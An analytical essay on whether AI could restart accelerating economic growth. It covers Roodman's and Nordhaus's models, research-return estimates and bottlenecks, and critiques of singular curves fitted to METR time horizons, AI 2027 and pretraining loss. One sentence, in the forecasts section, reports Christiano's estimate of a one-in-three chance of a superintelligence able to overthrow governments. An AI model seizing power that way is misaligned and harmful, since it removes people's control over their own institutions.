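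Roodman's model has random shocks and allows for some slow decades. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one contributor argues that slow periods tend to persist and that the model leaves this out. Because of the roughly 40 years of relative stagnation so far, the contributor would add at least 20 to 40 years to the model's date. The contributor also suggests that population growth may have driven the earlier acceleration. If so, the slowdown in output is partly a delayed effect of the fall in births.

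### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of acceleration inside the economy rather than fitting a date. He starts from a model in which firms can use either workers or "information capital", such as computers and software. If this capital can replace workers easily enough, it does more and more of the work. Growth then speeds up, because the economy can produce more of this capital but not more workers. In one simulation, the technology improves by 10 percent a year and growth becomes explosive after about 70 years.

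This model has no t*. The growth rate rises exponentially, but output stays finite at every date, and by "singularity" Nordhaus means growth above 20 percent a year. The forum discussion summarises what he found when he checked for six signs of it:

| Expected as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It is slowing |
| Nearly all income goes to capital | Capital's share is rising, but needs about 100 more years |
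| Capital becomes very cheap | Outside computing, its price is falling slowly |
| The capital stock grows relative to output | It is falling slowly |
| Information makes up most of the capital stock | Its share is rising, but needs more than 100 years |
| Wages grow faster and faster | Wage growth is slowing |

The productivity result is the most damaging because the theory is about faster productivity growth. In the United States, productivity grew fastest in the 1950s and has grown much more slowly since 1970. The estimates of a century or more are weaker evidence because Nordhaus extended slow trends in a straight line. That method would give a late date even if the trends were about to speed up.

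Capital's share of US income rose by about half a percentage point a year after 2000. At that rate it would reach 80 percent in about 2100. In the simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share reaches that level.

Nordhaus's data also predate the current AI boom, so they can't show whether AI has since changed any of these trends. Faster output growth alone wouldn't settle that, because building data centres adds to output straight away, whether or not the machines in them have made workers elsewhere more productive.

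### How the four readings did

None of the four readings predicted that population growth would start to slow 64 years before t*. Kapitza, Johansen and Sornette, and Korotayev all wrote after the slowdown had begun. A cutoff of one human lifetime would have given a date close to 1963, but Kapitza and Yakovenko proposed it only later.

Korotayev's reading describes the shape of the slowdown best. Growth slowed without a collapse, and the population should level off or decline gently later this century. But his date is wrong if t* is meant to be the inflection point, because yearly additions to the population peaked about 37 years before t*.

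Johansen and Sornette were right that the growth law would change, and it changed quite suddenly. A relation that had held since at least 1800 broke down around 1950 and had reversed by 1962. They were wrong about the crisis they feared. Bradshaw and colleagues count at least 27 disasters since 1800 that each killed at least a million people, and the population kept growing through all of them. The acceleration ended while life expectancy was rising and parents were beginning to have fewer children. Climate change could still cause such a crisis, but it has worsened while population growth was slowing, so it isn't a sign of an approaching population singularity.

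The modest reading, that t* marks only where the equation fails, easily fits what happened. Its supporters expected no event in 2026, and none occurred. But they could not tell whether the equation would fail in 1962 or 2022, a difference of several billion people.

The record of population and output has little bearing on the idea that a new mode of evolution is coming. Vinge and Kurzweil took their dates from computing, and Panov took his from milestones, so fewer births don't contradict any of them. World output slightly supports Hanson's version, since four decades of growth at about 3 percent look more like a steady growth mode than a hyperbola. But growth has stayed well below the rate his fitted model requires.

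The 1960 curve shows that a long and accurate fit does not make the predicted date reliable. It matched nearly two thousand years of data to within about 7 percent, but growth stopped following its law within two years of publication. Comparing totals was a slow way to detect this, because the population was still ahead of the curve thirty years later. A better first test of a similar forecast is whether growth still speeds up as the total increases.

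A single case can't show how often such curves fail early, or that output and milestones will depart from their curves for the same reason. Population growth helped accelerate world output, so output isn't an independent second case. Population growth depended on births, which have a biological limit and which parents can choose to reduce. Output needs more workers and researchers to keep accelerating, but if something other than births supplied them, it could accelerate even with a constant population.

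## Whether AI restarts the feedback that drove accelerating growth

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer modelled a feedback loop between people, ideas and output. As Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Kremer found that over the last million years the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to population. Smaller families have since broken the link from output to people. AI might supply researchers without births, and so might bring back accelerating growth.

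### Turning money into researchers

In Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander restates the loop in terms of money, crediting most of the ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. For most of history, extra wealth bought food, food raised the population, and a larger population included more inventors. In the industrial era, wealth bought machines instead, such as tractors, which replace many farmhands but can't invent anything. If AIs can do research and a richer economy buys more of them, wealth will again increase the number of inventors. Alexander thinks hyperbolic growth could then resume even if the AI isn't much smarter than people, at least until some other bottleneck appears.

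Davidson (2021) makes the same case at much greater length in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, where explosive growth means GWP growth above 30 percent a year. He dates the broken link to about 1880 because he follows the richest countries, while Alexander's date of 1960 is for the whole world. Since about 1900, output per person in the United States has grown by around 2 percent a year. The number of researchers grew exponentially over the last 80 years of that period, but growth didn't speed up because each advance took more research than the one before. Davidson argues that if AI can replace people in both production and research, we should expect accelerating growth by default, since a loop of the same form produced it before.

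Davidson also reports a survey in which every expert gave a 90 percent chance that growth in output per person would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100. The survey gave them growth figures for the twentieth century and didn't mention advanced AI, so their answers show what they expected from ordinary trends. Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is plausible too.

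### What Roodman's simulations add

Davidson's historical evidence comes largely from his colleague David Roodman, whose median date of 2047 appeared at the start of the report. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) begins in 10,000 BCE, with 4 million people each living on $400 a year, and ends in 2019, with an economy of $74 trillion. The random shocks in its model represent events such as a plague, which sets the economy back, or a lucky invention, which makes every later one come sooner.

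He ran the model 10,000 times from 10,000 BCE. In the median run, output became infinite in 1527. Of 20 runs he plotted, one had become infinite by 3000 BCE, and others still hadn't by 5000 CE. Luck in the model can therefore move the singularity by thousands of years. Restarting from actual output in 2019 narrows the range to 2047, plus or minus 16 years. If the model is right, the chance that output never becomes infinite is then one in 10⁶⁹, but the chance that the model is wrong must be vastly larger.

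Roodman checked this by fitting the model only to the data before a given date and simulating output at that date. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. If the model were right, three such results in a row would happen about once in a thousand tries. The four results since 1990 were all low. Roodman's test counts against Alexander's suggestion that the Industrial Revolution disappears into a single smooth curve if one plots doubling times.

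Ben Garfinkel doubts that growth before industrialization was hyperbolic at all. He argues that estimates of ancient output are too unreliable to establish a steady acceleration, and that the record may contain a long period of slow growth followed by one large jump. If so, the record isn't evidence of a general law of growth that AI could bring back into effect. Roodman replies that the data still allow a weaker feedback, but this doesn't answer Garfinkel's objection that the data are unreliable.

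Davidson also replies that growth first passed 0.03 percent a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent in about 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. He argues that even someone who trusts no theory of why this happened should hesitate to rule out another large increase after only 120 years of steady growth. This is a fair reason to keep an open mind, but it doesn't indicate when an increase might come or whether AI would cause it.

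In Roodman's simplest example, growth accelerates only if technology improves along with the other inputs. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In each generation, every stock grows by the amount of output. Labour, capital and skills therefore stay equal, and output is their common level multiplied by the level of technology. Output rises from 1 to 4, 36 and 1,764, growing by factors of 4, 9 and 49. If technology never improves, output only doubles each generation.

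If instead technology improves but the number of workers is fixed, growth in this toy economy still accelerates, though more slowly, because new technology is no harder to develop than old. Losing the population link therefore isn't enough to explain a century of steady growth. Ideas must also get harder to find, as Davidson says they do, and whether AI can restart the acceleration depends on how much harder they get.

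Roodman also tried a version with natural resources, which sunlight renews and production uses up. Plentiful resources bring the explosion forward by a thousand years, but the booming economy then exhausts them and collapses. Nobody in this model can save water or switch to cleaner energy, so Roodman treats the result as indicating only a direction. He reads the infinity as a sign that any system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable, and that output might soar, plunge or do both. He thinks AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion. But the instability comes from the feedback, and output since 1990 has been steadier than his model predicts, which suggests that the feedback is now weak.

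### The condition for a singularity in AI research

Economists usually describe research with the equation

dA/dt = δ·A^φ·L^λ,

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing technology affects further research. If φ is below 1, each percentage improvement takes more work than the last. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's results. With a fixed number of researchers and φ below 1, the growth rate falls as technology improves, so there is no singularity.

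Now suppose that AI does all the research on AI software, and let A be the efficiency of that software. On the same chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. L is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt ∝ A^(φ + λ).

This is the general growth law from the start of the report, with ε = φ + λ − 1. It has a singularity when φ + λ exceeds 1, and the time left until it is again 1/(εg), where g is the present growth rate of A.

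If φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.7, for example, ε is 0.2. The singularity is then about 17 years away if growth starts at 30 percent a year, and 5 years away if it starts at 100 percent. If φ is only 0.2, φ + λ is 0.9, so growth slows down and there is no singularity.

This calculation doesn't use the population of 1700 or the output of ancient Rome. The old t* came from the growth rate and feedback of a loop that ran through human births. A new loop would start from its own growth rate, with its own ε, so there is no reason to expect its t* to match the old one. If AI takeoff did come in 2047, its agreement with Roodman's curve would be a coincidence.

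### Estimates of the returns

Researchers can't easily measure φ and λ separately, so they compare growth rates. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual inference: if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research effort behind it, the feedback would be strong enough to explode once AI does the research. The ratio of the two growth rates is

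r = λ/(1 − φ),

and r is greater than 1 exactly when φ + λ is. In plain terms, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, find that AI software probably improves faster than the research effort grows. They conclude that AI that can take over its own development might produce far better AI within months, even without new chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares their estimated range with a new estimate and with earlier ones by Davidson and Tom Houlden, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

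| Estimate | Record | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | – | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

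Most of the ranges include 1, so they are compatible with both an explosion and a slowdown. Tadepalli's figure comes from dividing two nearly equal growth rates. The efficiency of AI on a fixed task has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and the staff of leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. The efficiency figure pools four estimates. The most relevant one tracks how much computing a model needs to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, and it alone would give an r of about 1.4.

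Even an r safely above 1 doesn't give a date. From the definitions above, ε = λ(1 − 1/r), so the time left also depends on λ, which the ratio of growth rates can't reveal. Take Tadepalli's efficiency growth of 0.92 a year (in continuous terms) and suppose that AI took over all the research at that speed:

| r | Years left if λ = 1 | Years left if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 17 | 33 |
| 1.89 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
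| 2.52 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

Faster growth at the moment of takeover would shorten all of these times. But when λ is 1, two central estimates of r from the same literature, 1.07 and 1.89, give times that differ by more than 14 years. If thousands of AI researchers working in parallel mostly repeat each other's experiments, λ is low, and the explosion comes later for the same r.

### Whether harder ideas prevent an explosion

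In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that research on improving intelligence should face diminishing returns, as other research does. AI laboratories have already used some of the easiest ideas, which can't be discovered again. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicate text from training data and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data.

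Computer chips are the standard example of diminishing returns. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that keeping up the doubling of chip density took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Over those four decades, density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled about four times, so each doubling of effort brought roughly five doublings of density, and r was about 5. Ideas were getting much harder to find, but returns were still far above the level required for an explosion. No explosion happened because people were doing the research, and better chips didn't supply more researchers.

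Thorstad is right about the direction of the effect, but an argument against an explosion has to show that returns are below the threshold, not just that they fall. The chess estimate of 0.83 is evidence that they are below it. Treating r as constant is also an assumption. The estimates come from years when human researchers were finding the first large gains in deep learning, and returns could be lower by the time AI takes over the research.

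### Bottlenecks

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones raised a different difficulty, which Tadepalli summarises. If a few essential tasks still need people, rapid progress on all the others can't sustain the growth of the whole. Tadepalli's model gives the ceiling. If AI can do a share α of research tasks and has unlimited computing power for them, the same human staff can raise total research by at most a factor of

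(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

σ (sigma) measures how far more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0, the tasks must stay in fixed proportion. Automating half of them then at most doubles research, because the staff can spend twice as long on each of the rest, and automating 90 percent raises it at most tenfold. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the limits are about 6 times for automating half the tasks and 370 times for automating 90 percent.

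Any fixed α therefore rules out an explosion. But α can change, and Tadepalli shows that an explosion can happen without full automation if the human share shrinks fast enough. To estimate how fast it shrinks, Tadepalli uses a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. From the lengths of 96 tasks from the evaluation organisation METR, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. The resulting measure of returns, which again has to exceed 1 for an explosion, is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

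An explosion requires both r and this measure of the spread of automation to be above 1. Both were above 1 in 49 percent of 200,000 random draws from the plausible values. Only r was 1 or below in 37 percent, only the spread of automation was in 7 percent, and both were in 7 percent. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent isn't the probability of an explosion. The figure also depends on assumptions that are hard to check, including that task lengths in an AI laboratory follow the same pattern as METR's.

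Tadepalli counts only the computing power that runs the AI researchers. They would also need computers to test their ideas, and Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how much this matters. The condition for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips depends on how well additional thinking can replace computing power:

| How well research labour replaces computing power | Condition for an explosion |
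|---|---|
| Well (elasticity above 1) | φ + λ > 1 |
| At the borderline (elasticity of 1) | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Poorly (elasticity below 1) | φ > 1 |

In the middle row, γ (gamma) is the weight of computing power in research. With φ = 0.5, λ = 0.7 and γ = 0.4, the left-hand sides are 1.2, 0.92 and 0.5, so only the first case explodes. The last condition is very demanding because if φ were above 1, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If cleverer thinking can't replace experiments on large models, the feedback loop inside a laboratory stalls until someone builds more chips.

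### The loop through the whole economy

In the historical argument, higher output pays for more AI, including more chips. The software loop runs on fixed hardware and doesn't depend on higher output, so in principle it could explode while GWP grew at 3 percent. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines both feedbacks in one model, in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive and higher output pays for more research. In the paper's simulation, automating all software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change the model's result if automation spreads fast enough.

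A small model shows why the economic loop is so powerful. Suppose machines can do every job, including research, so that output is A·K, where K is the stock of machines. If people invest a share s of output in new machines,

dK/dt = s·A·K

dA/dt = δ·A^φ·K^λ.

The stock of machines grows at the rate sA. With constant technology that is exponential growth, and any improvement in technology raises the rate. These equations have a singularity however hard ideas are to find. If λ is 1 and φ is −2, so that doubling A cuts the yearly gain from the same research to a quarter, the solution is

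A ∝ 1/(t* − t) and K ∝ 1/(t* − t)⁴.

Davidson finds that many ordinary growth models become explosive once capital can replace labour, including models that economists built to explain steady growth. This happens because machines multiply fast enough to make up for falling returns.

That result requires a much stronger assumption, that machines can replace every worker. Software can help with chemistry or law soon after someone writes it, but these machines would have to mine ore, build power stations and repair themselves. The equations also omit land and raw materials, and include no delay before new machines start producing. If people remain essential to even a few of these jobs, the ceiling from the previous section applies to the economy as well.

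### How the models avoid infinity

Researchers who use these equations generally expect something to stop the process before t*. Ord argues that the most important limit is the generation time, the time needed to go round the loop once, for instance by designing a better AI, training it and putting it to work. A minimum generation time would rule out infinity at a finite date, as the fixed steps do in Cortês and colleagues' model, though growth could still be faster than any exponential.

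The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the simplest case in 1985. AIs working as researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, with a singularity after four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, the singularity disappears, but growth remains very fast. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and each later one takes a month. Computers are 64 times as fast as at the start after four years, at the original t*, and about 260,000 times as fast a year later.

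Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time for each round of AI self-improvement. An AI can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, but improving only the instructions soon stops helping. Training a new model takes months, and a new way of making chips can take decades. Roodman makes a similar point about the whole economy, where people need time to adopt new inventions. Eth and Davidson consider AI that shortens its own training, but they don't suggest that this could continue without end.

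The path Ord considers most likely therefore has several phases. AI first improves exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the research, generation times shrink and the growth rate climbs. Once generation times can't shrink further, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate. Growth finally levels off because of some limit on chips, algorithms or training data. The middle of this path resembles one of Hanson's changes of growth mode. The end is an inflection of the kind Korotayev expects, though nothing links its timing to his date.

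This makes a singular curve hard to recognise while the growth is still under way. Suppose some measure of AI grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent after that. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow faster than exponentially but never reach infinity, though many people would mistake the curve for a hyperbola. Ord adds that returns over any limited period can't confirm or exclude a singularity without an assumption about later returns. Eth and Davidson's result and Tadepalli's both depend on such an assumption.

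### What current forecasts rest on

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recently came to expect a fast takeoff. Earlier in 2026, he thought superintelligence was probably the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

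Patel's main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research suits such models even better. Mathematicians value new concepts above long lists of proved conjectures, while an AI laboratory mainly wants to know which of many possible changes improve training. Patience and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields may be enough to find those changes.

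He also cites measurements from AI companies. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude, its model, led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest tenth of users increased their use of AI coding from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 a day over one summer.

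These figures are good evidence that AI now does part of the research, but much weaker evidence about r, because spending and the share of work that Claude leads are both inputs. Even a doubling of the pace is compatible with an r of 0.8, in which case progress speeds up when AI takes over and then gradually slows. The comparison with mathematics also leaves out the computing power needed to check results. A computer can check a finished proof with little computation, but finding out whether a new training method works on a large model requires training one, so computing power is again a bottleneck.

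Ege Erdil, who worked on the chess estimate and is now at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that better software alone will set off an explosion in the next three years. By an explosion he means a loop that continues through many orders of magnitude on roughly fixed computing power and data, and produces perhaps ten years of progress in six months. His median date for full automation is 2040. In an earlier interview with Patel, he and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that artificial general intelligence was about three decades away.

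His opponent in the debate, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, gives more than 50 percent. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and expects AI's remaining weaknesses, such as its need for enormous amounts of data, to disappear quickly after that. Christiano, whose ideas Alexander borrowed in 2019, now sees a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

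Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how far software can improve on the same chips. Better data on efficiency would help them settle this, but a better estimate of output in 5000 BCE would only move Roodman's t*. In Tadepalli's simulations, 0 percent of draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth end in an explosion, compared with 85 percent in the fastest fifth. Learning the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent.

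## Singular curves fitted to AI progress itself

People now fit singular curves to records of AI progress that cover only a few years, and some of the predicted singularity dates have already passed. Unlike population, AI capability has no natural unit, so a curve may become infinite because of the scale someone chose to measure it on.

### Five dates for an infinite time horizon

The most widely used scale is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates it from more than a hundred software tasks. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

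Soon afterwards, a writer on the forum LessWrong fitted the horizons with

H = C/(t* − t)^q.

With q = 1 the curve is the population hyperbola, and a larger q makes it start climbing earlier and moves t* later. The writer expected some measure of technology to diverge before a technological singularity, as a material's response does near a phase transition. The post gave a date for each q from 1 to 5, and the time between that date and the first month-long task (about 167 working hours). The curves all pass close to GPT-5's horizon, which is enough to calculate their values at later dates.

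| q | Fitted t* | Month-long tasks | Horizon on 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 | 5 November 2025 | No value |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 | Early April 2026 | No value |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 | Late July 2026 | No value |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 | Mid-October 2026 | About 8 work weeks |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 | Mid-December 2026 | About 3 work weeks |

The first three dates have passed, and time horizons are still finite. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) reports a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released later in November 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The q = 3 curve gives 10 hours for that month, so it still looked like a good fit nine months before its t*.

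The third date, 15 November 2026, fell two days after von Foerster's by coincidence. Five days later, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

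That is well below the q = 4 and q = 5 curves, although the gap is smaller if each model is placed at its release date, as on METR's chart. A systematic error in the human completion times could also move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, according to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026). The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of that analysis, so it is a better test.

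On a singular curve, the doubling time is 0.69(t* − t)/q, which shrinks as t approaches t*. For q = 5, it should have fallen from 3.9 months in August 2025 to 1.8 months in November 2026. According to Faisal, METR's estimate of the doubling time went from roughly four months to 3.6. A plain exponential that starts at GPT-5's horizon and doubles every four months reaches 33 hours by 20 November 2026, close to a work week.

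### An error that reversed the result

The LessWrong post reported that the singular curves fitted better than an exponential. A reply on the same forum found that the comparison was unfair, because the post had fitted the singular curves to the horizons themselves and the exponential to their logarithms, then measured all the errors in hours.

An error of a factor of two counts equally for a ten-second and a two-hour horizon when measured in logarithms, but only the two-hour error matters when measured in hours. The exponential had been fitted in logarithms but scored in hours. When the replier fitted it in hours, like the q = 2 curve, its total squared error fell from 1.29 to 0.107, about half the q = 2 curve's 0.209. The exponential also fitted better when the replier fitted both curves to logarithms. The original writer accepted the correction. METR had already found in March 2025 that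 an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola.

The fits in the original post were another sign that a curve with no t* describes the data better. They kept improving as q rose, all the way to q = 40, but the writer set high values aside because the exponents of physical phase transitions are usually close to 1. Each step in q moves t* about half a year later, so q = 40 would put it in the mid-2040s. As q and t* increase together, the singular curve approaches an ordinary exponential, which here has a doubling time of four and a half months, the same as in the corrected exponential fit.

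The singular fits didn't settle what happens next. The person who replied found that two other curves fitted about as well as the singular one: a curve that levels off, and a curve that grows faster than an exponential but has no singularity.

### What an infinite time horizon would mean

Suppose a model has a fixed chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of a task. At 1 percent an hour, it completes half of the tasks that take a person 69 hours, and at 0.1 percent, half of those that take about 690 hours. The horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate, so it becomes infinite only when the error rate reaches zero.

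The error rate then has the same role as 1/N in the population fits. With q = 1 it reaches zero at t*, but if the horizon grows exponentially it never does. A model with an infinite horizon would succeed at least half the time on tasks of any length. People don't meet that standard, since METR's human testers also fail more often on longer tasks.

The LessWrong post gives a more modest interpretation, that AI would be able to do any task a professional software engineer can do. Such an AI would transform the software industry but might still be unable to make research breakthroughs.

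A fitted horizon can also become extremely large because the test no longer has tasks hard enough for the model. If a model completes nearly every task, the data no longer show the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50 percent. METR's older set of tasks already had this problem. Cotra gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon and calls the benchmark nearly saturated. On 8 May 2026, two days after the second fitted date, METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The new tasks introduced in November made longer horizons measurable again.

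Measuring AI progress by how long tasks take humans can distort the curve even before a test runs out of harder tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared how long 228 tasks took humans with how difficult they were for 26 AI models. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improved steadily would appear to speed up when it entered the 2-to-30-minute range and slow down when it left.

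METR's tasks also leave out much of what people do at work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Even if the time horizon became infinite on software tasks that a computer can grade, it could remain finite on choosing what to research.

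### A singularity in the number of papers

In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Pedersen (2026) half-jokingly fitted hyperbolas to five measures related to AI: scores on MMLU (a broad test of knowledge), the amount of text a dollar buys from a model, the time between major releases, the share of code written by AI, and the number of papers on "emergent" behaviour (abilities that appear unexpectedly as models grow).

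Choosing the t* with the smallest total error didn't work, because the best date was always the latest one allowed. A hyperbola whose singularity is far away looks like a straight line, and straight lines fitted most of the data well. Pedersen therefore looked for measures that a hyperbola fitted better with one t* than with earlier or later ones. Only the paper count met this test, with a t* on a Tuesday in 2034.

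After a reader found three wrong MMLU scores, Pedersen corrected them, but the fitted singularity date did not change because only the papers determined it. Pedersen concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while human attention to AI is accelerating, and that people may lose the ability to make collective decisions about AI before machines reach a singularity.

The paper count measures attention more than capability, and it can't become infinite, because researchers can write only so many papers. But the other four measures don't show that machines improve at a constant rate. MMLU scores can't exceed 100 percent, so they have to flatten however capable the models become. Pedersen took the logarithm of the text per dollar, so a straight line there means exponential growth. The series for AI-written code has only two points, and a hyperbola of this form can fit two points perfectly.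 Picking the one measure in five that has a t* also makes the curve more likely to be an accident.

### The curve in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, came with a model of when AI could replace human programmers at AI companies. The model assigned about 40 percent probability to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. It used the horizon for 80 percent success, starting at 15 minutes, and a first doubling time of 4.5 months.

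A computational physicist who went through the code pointed out that such a curve becomes infinite by construction. The doublings take 4.5, 4.05, 3.6 months and so on, and like the flights of the bouncing ball they add up to a finite time, 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. In general t* comes T₀/α after the start, where T₀ is the first doubling time and α is the fraction by which each doubling shortens. The horizon is

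H = H₀/(1 − αt/T₀)^q, with q = ln 2/(−ln(1 − α)).

For α = 0.1, q is about 6.6, so this curve belongs to the same family as the LessWrong curves. The starting horizon H₀ has no effect on t*, so the curve would reach infinity on the same day even if H₀ were one nanosecond.

The forecasters stopped the curve before the singularity, at the time horizon they thought an AI programmer would need, which was 1.5 months for one of them and ten years for another. But close to a singularity, this choice hardly matters. With their central values, the curve reaches the 1.5-month horizon after about 29 months and the ten-year horizon after about 37, a gap of about 8 months. On an exponential with the same first doubling time, the gap is 28 months. The forecast therefore depended mostly on the assumed 10 percent, which the original model didn't treat as uncertain.

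The best argument offered for the curve was that longer tasks require few new skills. Someone who can manage a week-long project may already have most of the skills a year-long one needs. The physicist doubted this for AI, which has fewer worked examples of long projects to learn from. Fithian's results don't support the argument either. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, so later doublings of task length don't seem to get easier within the measured range.

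Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the model, disagreed with the physicist on method but accepted some criticisms. He agreed to drop one argument for the curve, and his revised version treats the rate at which doublings shorten as uncertain. The group replaced the model in December 2025, but the new model's results still depend heavily on the assumption that doublings shorten. When one reader set horizons to grow exponentially with the computing power and efficiency of training, the forecast date for an automated programmer was as late as 2042.

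The original curve rose too fast. GPT-5's horizon for 80 percent success was 25 minutes, but a reader of tdo's post noted that the graph in *AI 2027* showed four hours by the end of 2025. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts the scenario's horizons at more than 100 times those that OpenAI and Google find in their daily work. Part of that gap exists because real work is messier than METR's tasks, so the gap overstates the curve's error on those tasks.

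### One change of pace

The most striking recent acceleration is in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). A METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, with the lines meeting in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 per year before that date and by 0.156 per year after it, about seven times as fast.

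Loss can't become infinite by falling, because it can't go below zero, which would already mean perfect prediction. A singular curve would instead make the pace of improvement infinite. (Someone could also plot 1/loss, which would head for infinity as the straight line for loss approached zero. Real code is never perfectly predictable, so the line has to flatten first.)

Two different paces are always enough to calculate a t*. Suppose the pace was 0.022 in early 2024 and 0.156 in mid-2026, roughly the middle of each period. If the pace is inversely proportional to the time left, t* falls in about November 2026. If it is inversely proportional to the square of the time left, t* falls in late 2027. If OpenAI moved from one steady pace to another, there is no t*. All three fit the two numbers equally well. A third pace would help to tell them apart, because on a singular curve the improvement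 has to speed up again, and by more each time.

A single jump also has an ordinary explanation. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research all at once. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. This unusually slow pace makes the later one look more dramatic. Mowshowitz still thinks progress is accelerating, and doubts Toby Ord's concern that the graph's shape is a measurement artefact.

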